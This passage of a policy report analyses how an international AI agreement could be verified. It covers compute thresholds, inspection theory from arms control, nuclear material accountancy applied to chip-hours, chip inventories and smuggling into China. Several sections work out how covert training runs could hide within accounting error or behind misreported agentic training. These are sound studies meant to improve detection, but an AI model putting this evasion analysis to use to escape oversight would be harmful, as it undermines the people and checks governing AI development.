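Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. They also accept that a government could abuse the power to centralize chips and track researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

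Critics also object to controls on what private individuals may own. Opponents of Plan A's milder chip tracking called it a "global panopticon", a charge that Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, admits that something would be lost if individuals could not own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, but argues that hampering a few people's projects is better than setting the limit so high that everyone dies.

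Households would notice little, since MIRI puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The burden would fall on universities and small companies. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so a lab with slightly more would have to move its chips to a monitored site. Training the 3.8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, at about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, would need the signatures of an American and a Chinese inspector. Whether this burden is justified depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is.

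Monitoring could also become harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, so the size at which clusters need monitoring would fall at the same rate. If that continued, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their main reasons for proposing restrictions on research as well as chips.

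## The case against relying on compute to find dangerous training

Supporters of registries and supporters of a ban both use training compute to decide which runs matter, and want outsiders to check how chips are used. Critics argue that compute is a poor guide to danger, that the checks would expose valuable secrets, and that the people running the checks would gain too much power.

### Compute as a measure of danger

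*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the thresholds in Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker's main evidence comes from a public ranking of downloadable language models. Over two years, more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker attributes much of the progress to better data and training techniques.

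These comparisons are less damaging to thresholds than they look, because compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. A model with 4.5% of BLOOM's parameters takes as much compute as BLOOM if it trains on 22 times as much data. Hooker's other complaints are harder to answer. No government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and known harms, such as toxic output and leaks of memorized data, occur in models far below both levels. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) restates her objection and adds that fine-tuning, which can change a model's behavior considerably, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training.

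Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, reply that Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and would not use it alone to decide what a developer must do. They would use it as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer examination, such as tests of dangerous capabilities. The filter has to work before the model exists, which rules out better measures of risk. Developers can estimate compute in advance, outsiders can check it, and a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model.

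Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with several measures of performance. This might work well for regulating known models. Heim and Koessler have the better argument about finding undeclared runs, where Hooker's approach is much less useful because a hidden model would not appear in the yearly ranking and nobody could test its performance.

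Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, but a law that exempts non-agentic AI could not follow that advice. They exclude post-training because research on how performance grows with compute concerns pre-training, post-training uses comparatively little compute, and developers repeat it too often to measure it each time. They put fine-tuning at about 1% of pre-training compute, and at 14% in the largest ordinary case they know of. For a pre-training run of 10^25 FLOP, that is between 10^23 and 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or between 29 and 400 H100s for 100 days. If a developer used this stage to turn an exempt model into an agent, the compute used for the illegal part would not be counted. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A law with this exemption would therefore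 need a separate, lower threshold for post-training, like the one in the MIRI draft.

Even a well-chosen compute threshold can't distinguish a Scientist AI from an agent of the same size, so inspectors would still have to look at code, data or training records.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Owners have good reasons to keep inspectors away from those records. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this conflict between inspection and secrecy is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. Fear of cheating can't explain the shortage of agreements, the paper argues, because a state could always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere.

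Coe and Vaynman put this into a model in which one state monitors and the other may secretly arm. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the second state will not cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for keeping the agreement, which an exposed violator loses. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of success, costs a tenth of the reward and would bring a gain of five times the reward. Then τ must be at least one-third to sustain the agreement. If the gain is eight times the reward, τ must be at least two-thirds. So if governments come to see advanced AI as more decisive, they will need better detection to sustain the same agreement.

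This minimum is the transparency requirement. A second condition, the security requirement, sets a maximum on how much the inspected state can reveal before the other side would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. That result is the best theoretical argument for research on confidential verification.

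Historical cases show what happens when the two requirements conflict. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the world, and that failure contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers' most successful agreement covered only large warships, which each power could count through espionage, without inspectors. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

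Coe and Vaynman also compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weaponization is quick, small in scale, and could happen at many military bases, so inspectors would have to see far more to be equally confident. Large pre-training runs are more like production, and agentic post-training is more like weaponization. An exemption would thus shift inspectors' attention from pre-training, which is easier to monitor, to agentic post-training, which is harder.

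### Daley's feedback loop

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this work to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set size on covered chips, and failing to declare one would be a violation. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare selected records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would only give each side warning of what the other was doing, without capping anyone's AI. Daley considers this weaker bargain easier to reach.

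Even this modest agreement would expose sensitive information. An inspector checking the size of a run could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are, and which data centers do national-security work. An adversary could also combine summary reports with satellite images and hiring data, or store them until better AI can extract more from them. Daley expects a feedback loop in which a country that fears espionage restricts access, leaving doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement would then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which would increase the fear of espionage.

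Daley uses the negotiations for a nuclear test ban to show how governments settle such doubts. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number was a political judgment, not a seismological one, about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

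The same dispute can arise over Shavit's sampling formula. In the earlier example of a single company, a 90% chance of detection required 771 inspections a year. A 50% chance would require about 230, and a 99% chance about 1,540. A government can't use the formula to decide which of these is enough. Opponents of an agreement can always ask for the highest number of inspections, then cite the intrusion as a reason to reject the agreement.

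Scholars disagree about which obstacle comes first. Panda and McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, write in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, at home and abroad, though technology also imposed limits. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reports that nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no oversight at all, and calls this a political choice. Coe and Vaynman think domestic hawks win mainly because the conflict between transparency and security is usually severe. If so, better confidentiality would weaken the hawks' case, though if Daley is right, they may simply ask for more. In a later book, Vaynman finds, more hopefully, that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead states that expect deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

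### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

Shavit's fingerprints are one of several ways to limit what inspectors see. Baker and colleagues would use devices that both sides have examined, and would analyze sensitive data on small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Amodo wants the parties to agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, while the owner withholds the model's parameters, the data and unrelated details of the infrastructure. In China, Dong points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data.

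*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. It was published in November by the Safe AI Forum, which organizes international dialogues on AI safety. The paper describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and warns that some methods are more mature than others. To get an exemption, the owner of a training run would have to make a claim such as "this run used no reinforcement learning", and would need to reveal only enough to prove it.

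Such methods need what Daley calls "filterability", which means that the inspected side can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, without having to trust their promise to ignore everything else. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind in six limited verification tasks. Daley acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether the same can work for a whole agreement, against a hostile state.

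None of these methods can keep the chips' locations secret, because an inventory has to include them. Scher and colleagues also want the chips to be easy to disable, a risk Coe and Vaynman warn about in their security requirement. A government that fears an attack on its data centers will hesitate to gather its chips in a few places and disclose the addresses.

Cryptography also can't create a shared interest in an agreement. Daley assumes one, and admits that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to join. NIPP, an American defense think tank, argues that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain from slowing everyone else down. Diplomacy is at an early stage. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the US and China agreed in September to continue their talks and proposed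 a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would be less demanding than Daley's agreement, which also covers runs where nothing has gone wrong.

### Who would hold the power

Supporters of Plan A, which is part of the *AI 2040* scenario, call its verification "trustless", meaning that neither country could cheat even if it wanted to. Friedman disputes this in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that each side would still have to trust the first count of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. He notes that the scenario's own writers see a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. He also thinks they overlook how AI could concentrate more power in China's ruling party.

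*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see all use of compute but contains no procedures for deciding what to do next. This matters because the evidence will often be ambiguous. Suppose an authority checks 1,000 data centers, one of which hides a violation, with a test that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest sites. It should expect about ten false alarms, and only about one alarm in twelve will be real. Coe and Vaynman leave this problem out of their model by assuming that monitoring can miss violations but never produces false alarms. Disputes over which runs count as agentic would add to the unclear cases, and an official who decides them could easily favor one company or punish another.

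Baker and colleagues accept that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralize power. They propose limiting it to large-scale computing, thoroughly vetting the taps and sensors and restricting what they can do, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. These safeguards are sensible, but each makes detection or enforcement harder. Limiting verification to large-scale computing protects small laboratories but also excludes a hidden post-training run on 290 chips. Joint approval stops one government from shutting down another's data centers on a pretext, but a violator with a vote could block a response. Plan A would instead allow faster enforcement because, according to Astral Codex Ten, its chips would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time.

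Astral Codex Ten defends Plan A's chip rules by comparing them to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, where factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections but most people notice little. It estimates that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in how strictly it is regulated, and might add a few percent to chip prices. The comparison is a fair reply to the charge that governments would watch everyone's computer, but it is less reassuring about abuse by officials. The essay concedes that a government might adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as its ban on new open-weight models, and drop those that spread it. In the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a defender of Plan A argues that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives, which would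 leave advanced AI in the hands of fewer companies and countries and let the public see less of how it works.

### The facts in dispute

Supporters of registries, supporters of a ban and their critics differ in how much risk and intrusion they would accept. They also make different assumptions about five factual questions.

- How many AI chips are already missing from any record that an authority could obtain? In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan estimates that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the agreement. Scher and colleagues worry about much smaller collections of chips.
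- Can a cloud provider recognize that a customer is renting chips for an undeclared run, without reading the customer's code and data?
- How large can a hidden data center be before its power use or satellite images give it away? If countries can find the important sites from outside, they can avoid some of the intrusive inspections that Coe and Vaynman consider so damaging to agreements.
- Can inspectors at a declared site tell when an operator misreports agentic training as something else, using checks narrow enough for the owner to accept?
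- How quickly will the runs that matter shrink as algorithms improve? Registries and bans can both adapt to a slow decline by lowering their thresholds, but a fast one would soon bring them to computers that even Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor.

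## How nuclear material accountancy works and how far it carries over to chips

Compute accounting checks that the declared uses of a set of chips add up to all the work the chips did. It copies a method that nuclear inspectors have used for decades. The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962 and still depends on bookkeeping. In describing its newer, country-by-country approach, the IAEA (2014) wrote that accountancy and its verification in the field would remain at the core of its work. The nuclear record shows that a large loss can go unnoticed even when the accounts are honest.

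### The material balance

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. Safeguards are the accounts and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts this material to weapons. As the IAEA (2022) explains in its safeguards glossary, the operator of a plant divides it into material balance areas, zones in which it can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. For each area and each period, usually a year, the operator then calculates

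material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, it should hold 600 kg according to its records. If the operator measures 590 kg, the material unaccounted for, or MUF, is 10 kg. Inspectors examine the records and measure a random sample of the material themselves.

A store of sealed fuel rods contains countable items, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result points to a mistake or diversion of material. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, so it handles liquids and powders. Its MUF is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error and material stays behind in pipes and filters.

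The IAEA decides which losses matter by using the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the uranium is uranium-235. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further processing, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures are conventions, and some estimates of the plutonium needed for a weapon are lower. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014), eight metric tons of plutonium would in theory give a country like Japan about 2,600 weapons, or about one for every 3 kg.

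Detection also has to be timely. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA set a goal of detecting a sudden loss within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months if the material is still inside used fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match the time a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts.

Inspectors must also choose a detection probability, which is the chance that they notice a real loss, and a false alarm probability, which is the chance that they report a loss when nothing is missing. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) cites guidelines from the IAEA's expert advisers that call for a detection probability of at least 90 to 95% and a false alarm rate below 5%. With the same instruments, inspectors can catch more losses only by accepting more false alarms.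 False alarms interrupt production, and if they happen often, operators may ignore alarms or switch off the equipment.

### What a 1% error can hide

Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, which is the planned output the Center for Public Integrity gives for Japan's Rokkasho plant. SRS Watch (2023) gives an industry figure of 6.6 tons. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1% when such a plant closes its material balance, so the standard error of the material unaccounted for (MUF) is about 80 kg.

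Assume that the errors follow a bell curve. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors should raise an alarm only if the MUF exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg. A real loss of exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because the measured MUF is as likely to be below the true loss as above it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

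smallest loss reliably detected = 3.29 × standard error = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) reports a similar figure, 246 kg, which Marvin Miller of MIT calculated for Rokkasho in 1990. Losing one significant quantity would shift the MUF by only a tenth of a standard error and raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. To detect that loss reliably, the plant would need to reduce its measurement error to 0.03%.

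Smaller plants are much easier to check. The German plant WAK produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009, *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*). With the same 1% error, inspectors could detect a loss of about 10 kg from its accounts, which is close to one significant quantity.

More frequent balances make sudden losses easier to detect. The 8,000 kg plant handles about 154 kg in a week, so in principle weekly accounts with a 1% error could reveal an abrupt loss of 5 kg. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so operators would have to rely on less precise measurements of material still in process. Weekly accounts are also less effective at detecting slow theft, because a consistent error, such as that of a scale that always reads 1% too high, does not cancel out over many weeks as random errors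 tend to.

The IAEA acknowledged that it could not meet its goal at large plants. According to Kuperman and colleagues, it adopted a looser target based on what the instruments of the time could detect. The agency left this target out of its 1991 criteria, which Lyman suggests could be seen as a way to conceal how little conventional accounting could detect.

Accountancy can detect large losses, but often slowly, and real discrepancies have taken years to explain. By 1994, a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had a MUF of about 69 kg. Much of this was powder stuck inside the sealed cabinets where the plant handled plutonium, but the instrument that measured the powder had an error of about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. Lyman reports that the operator at first resisted cutting the cabinets open, then spent $100 million on cleaning and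 replacing them, and in November 1996 announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. Nobody noticed for eight months, until the accounting staff found the discrepancy before any safety instrument gave a warning.

### Seals and cameras

Seals and cameras reduce how much material inspectors have to remeasure. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records what happens between visits. If neither shows anything suspicious, inspectors can usually keep relying on the earlier measurement. A broken seal does not prove theft, so the IAEA settles such cases by measuring the material again.

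Kuperman and colleagues consider these devices useful but no substitute for better accounts, because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps to seal or film them all. Inspectors can also compare many independent readings. At WAK, inspectors were on duty or on call around the clock and copied data from the paper recorders of 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson note that the operator would have found it very difficult to falsify the data from several recorders consistently. Separate sensors for a data center's power, cooling and network traffic would offer similar protection against falsification.

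### Undeclared sites and the Additional Protocol

Accounts, seals and cameras apply only to material and places that inspectors know about. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret program to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had regularly inspected its declared material. Those inspections did not detect the secret program because it was outside the accounts.

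Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), who study safeguards culture, treat the system before 1991 as a separate stage. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform program to check whether a country's declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, a voluntary supplementary agreement. Countries that accept it must also report on uranium mines, fuel cycle research, and exports of specified equipment. Inspectors can visit more places and wipe surfaces there for dust, since microscopic particles can reveal past nuclear work.

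The Protocol changes what the IAEA can conclude. Hiroshima for Peace reports that, for one year in the early 2020s, the IAEA found that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use. For 45 countries without a Protocol in force, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. Even with a Protocol, detection is not certain. Lyman writes that the IAEA's director of safeguards conceded that the agency's powers do not guarantee that it will discover every undeclared activity. Kuperman and colleagues criticize the IAEA for relaxing inspections at declared plants in countries where it has found no sign of hidden ones, because they doubt that it can find all hidden plants.

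A chip registry would need its own version of the Protocol from the start. Sales records and factory monitoring could replace the reports on equipment exports, but training leaves no trace comparable to radioactive dust, so inspectors would have to find hidden sites by other means, such as supply records, power use, satellite images and informants.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have also never accepted full nuclear safeguards. As recognized nuclear-weapon states, they give the IAEA a list of facilities, and it selects some of them for safeguards. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA's conclusions for these states covered only selected facilities. A compute agreement that covered every large data center would require more of the two countries than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

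### Counting chips and accounting for their hours

AI chips are countable items, like sealed fuel rods, so the number unaccounted for should be zero. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none are removed.

Inspectors would not need to check every serial number. The IAEA calculates the size of a random sample as

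items to check = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the number missing, and β is the accepted chance of overlooking the loss. If 290 of 100,000 chips were missing, checking about 1,030 would give inspectors a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. If only 29 were missing, they would have to check about 9,800, which is still manageable. Inspectors would also have to confirm that each item is a working chip of the declared type.

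A perfect count shows that the chips are there but not what they did. Their work is a flow, which inspectors can measure in chip-hours:

unaccounted chip-hours = available chip-hours − declared use − confirmed idle time

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 876 million chip-hours in a year. If 2% are unaccounted for, that is 17.5 million chip-hours, equal to 2,000 chips running all year. At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the EU's notification threshold. An error of 2% would be a good result, since Dean and Larsen expect about 6% from robust auditing.

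If 2% is the standard error of the accounts, an even larger run could escape detection. The table applies the nuclear formula to both examples, using the 10^24 FLOP training limit from the MIRI draft treaty as the amount that matters.

| | Plutonium plant | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Annual flow | 8,000 kg | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Amount that matters | 8 kg | 10^24 FLOP |
| Share of annual flow | 0.1% | 0.08% |
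| Standard error | 1%, or 80 kg | 2%, or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Smallest loss reliably detected | 263 kg | 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Multiple of the amount that matters | 33 | 83 |

In both cases, the amount that matters is about a thousandth of the annual flow, and the measurement error is at least ten times that amount. With a 2% error, inspectors could reliably detect a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP from yearly accounts only at sites with fewer than about 1,200 chips. Gathering chips into a few large sites, as Scher and colleagues propose, would therefore make it harder to account for chip-hours, although the chips themselves would be easier to count. Inspectors could regain some precision by dividing a site into smaller balance areas, provided that the errors in different areas are independent.

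Unlike a plutonium plant, a data center doesn't have to stop work and clean out its equipment to close the balance, so it could use logs and sensors to do this every day. A secret run using the whole site could reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, but it would leave a large gap in the daily accounts. A run on 290 chips for 100 days would be harder to detect because it would take up only 0.3% of each day's work. If the 2% error varied randomly from day to day, the combined accounts for those 100 days would have about a 42% chance of exposing the run, at a 5% false alarm rate. If the error were the same every day, the chance would be about 7%, barely above the false alarm rate.

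Systematic errors are likely because inspectors have to estimate utilization. The chip-hours that yield 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization would yield 1.1 × 10^26 at 44%. An inspector who cannot tell these two rates apart could miss a run of 10^25 FLOP alongside the declared one. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilization as an open research problem.

More precise measurement does little to detect false records. The IAEA treats losses hidden within the measurement error separately from losses hidden by falsified accounts, which inspectors can expose only by measuring the material themselves. For chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could repeat parts of the declared work to check whether a job needed the chip-hours the operator reported. The aim is to show that the chip-hours left after the verified work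 are too few for a violation.

The nearest equivalent of a seal may be a limit on how much data can pass between groups of chips. *Mechanisms* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, but it could not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run efficiently. Such a limit would reduce the need for precise accounts of every hour of chip use, but it would not rule out a small post-training run, since 128 H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP on their own in about 23 days.

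Under the nuclear system, a country can also protect secrets by asking for a special balance area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure only what enters and leaves. Such arrangements may take negotiation. Kuperman and colleagues recount that in 2004 inspectors found large parts of Brazil's Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings, and that the two sides agreed on a visit later that year. A data center operator could similarly let inspectors measure power and network traffic at the boundary of a cluster while keeping the code inside.

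### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody can store a chip-hour and measure it again later. At Tokai, most of the missing plutonium was still in the cabinets, so the operator could settle the dispute by recovering it. If nobody recorded what a chip did months ago, inspecting the chip today is unlikely to show it. Compute accounts therefore depend on records made at the time, such as sensor readings or the model fragments that Shavit's firmware would save.

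Chips also have a wide range of legitimate uses, and an operator can break the rules without any chips or chip-hours going missing. For example, an operator could pass off an agent as a Scientist AI under an exemption while the books still balanced. Plutonium has civilian uses too, but a missing bomb's worth is a problem whatever the explanation. A closer nuclear parallel is the misuse of a declared plant, such as a civilian enrichment plant whose operators secretly use the same kind of machines to make highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can check for this because dust from the equipment shows how far the uranium has been enriched. They have no equally simple physical test for how agentic a training run is.

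A finished model can also be copied, so it can be stolen while the original stays in place, and accounts based on subtraction would show no loss. Recovering stolen plutonium takes it away from the thief, but seizing the chips after training does not remove copies that have already left the building. A model is ready to use, or nearly ready, when its training ends, whereas stolen plutonium needs days or weeks of work before it becomes part of a weapon. The one-month detection goal for plutonium would be acceptable for a hidden run that lasts 100 days, but far too slow for one that takes over a large site for an afternoon.

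### What a significant quantity of compute would be

By direct analogy, a significant quantity of compute would be the approximate amount for which nobody can rule out that training produces a dangerous agent. Physicists can base the figure for plutonium on how a bomb works, but nobody can yet calculate one for AI, because it depends on the algorithms, the data and the model from which training starts.

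The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium but 75 kg in low-enriched uranium, which needs more enrichment before it can be used in a weapon. A pre-trained model resembles highly enriched uranium because it has already been through most of the process, and this supports the MIRI draft's lower limit for post-training.

A country can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of nuclear material from safeguards, such as gram quantities in instruments. But safeguards apply again if someone processes or stores the exempt material together with safeguarded material. Similarly, a Scientist AI could lose its exemption as soon as a developer used it as the starting point for another training run.

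Any such figure for compute would soon be out of date. Plutonium's significant quantity was 8 kg when Miller wrote in 1990, and the IAEA still used that figure in 2022. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 8 kg would become 33 grams in five years. An authority would have to revise a compute figure at least annually, and its inspectors would need to improve their accounts just as quickly.

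The authority would also be tempted to choose a figure its inspectors could meet, as the IAEA did with its looser target. It would do better to base the legal threshold on the danger and publish the detection threshold separately, even if the two are far apart.

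## How many AI chips are already outside any inventory

Compute accounting needs an initial list of chips. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that they knew of no central record of the millions of AI chips already in existence. A government that starts an inventory now will therefore begin with an incomplete list.

### How an inventory would work

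For new chips, the inventory would begin at the factory, as in Shavit's design and the MIRI draft. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced AI chips. Each plant would report the serial number, model and first buyer of every chip. The buyer and seller would both report each sale to the register, so that inspectors could compare their reports. Inspectors would also spot-check chips at random. A chip would leave the inventory only with a certificate of destruction. Scher and Thiergart rate a register of owners and locations as highly feasible within a year.

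Chips already sold are harder to register because governments would have to trace where they went. The MIRI draft treaty would do this by combining sales records with mandatory reports, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If these companies cooperated, governments could fill in most of the inventory fairly quickly, and would then spend most of their effort tracing the other 29%.

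### Why track chips instead of searching for buildings

An authority could instead look for secret data centers, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be less reliable. They estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and expect a state could hide it. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several sites, so finding only the largest buildings would not be enough.

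A search for buildings would also lead inspectors to many irrelevant ones. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of the power used by data centers goes to work other than AI. Some of the irrelevant buildings house classified government networks, and governments would resist visits to them. Chips are closer than buildings to what the rules aim to control.

Scher and Thiergart would still use both methods, and they think a search for buildings may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter. Their argument for tracking is strongest for chips that haven't been made yet, because an authority still has to search for any chip that disappeared before tracking began.

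### The world stock and the smuggled share

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an essay for Epoch AI (You, 2026), estimates the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents. That fits Epoch AI's other figures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would have passed 40 million by autumn 2026.

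These totals are estimated from revenue, prices and company statements, because chipmakers mostly do not publish exact sales. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the 90% range for most estimates spans about a factor of two. With errors that large, subtracting the known chips from the estimated total could not reveal a loss of a few percent. An inventory has to start from the manufacturers' own records because those would be precise enough.

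Smuggling to China is the best-documented way that chips end up outside inventories. Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to export its most powerful chips there, and it usually refuses to grant one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world stock and roughly a third of China's computing power.

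Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90% of them from two cases. It then lowered the total for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers on the Chinese gray market by the amount each sells, which gave 700,000.

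The agreement between the two results is encouraging, but both depend on assumptions. Epoch AI based the detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it acknowledges that the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80%. Earlier estimates do little to reduce this uncertainty. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The ChinaTalk estimate and Epoch AI's model of the gray market both build on the think tank's estimate, so the three are not independent.

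### Export controls as a trial run

Export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. Trade statistics suggest that many servers went on to China anyway. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, but comparing both countries' records is meant to reveal gaps of this size.

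The largest criminal case concerns servers worth $2.5 billion. FDD (2026), an American think tank, reports that prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to ship the servers to Chinese customers. The charges are unproven, and the indictment does not name the company. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly states that $510 million of the servers reached China in April and May 2025. The charges became public ten months later, in March 2026. Officials had put a hold on shipments to the buyer well before that, but a 100-day training run could have finished in the meantime.

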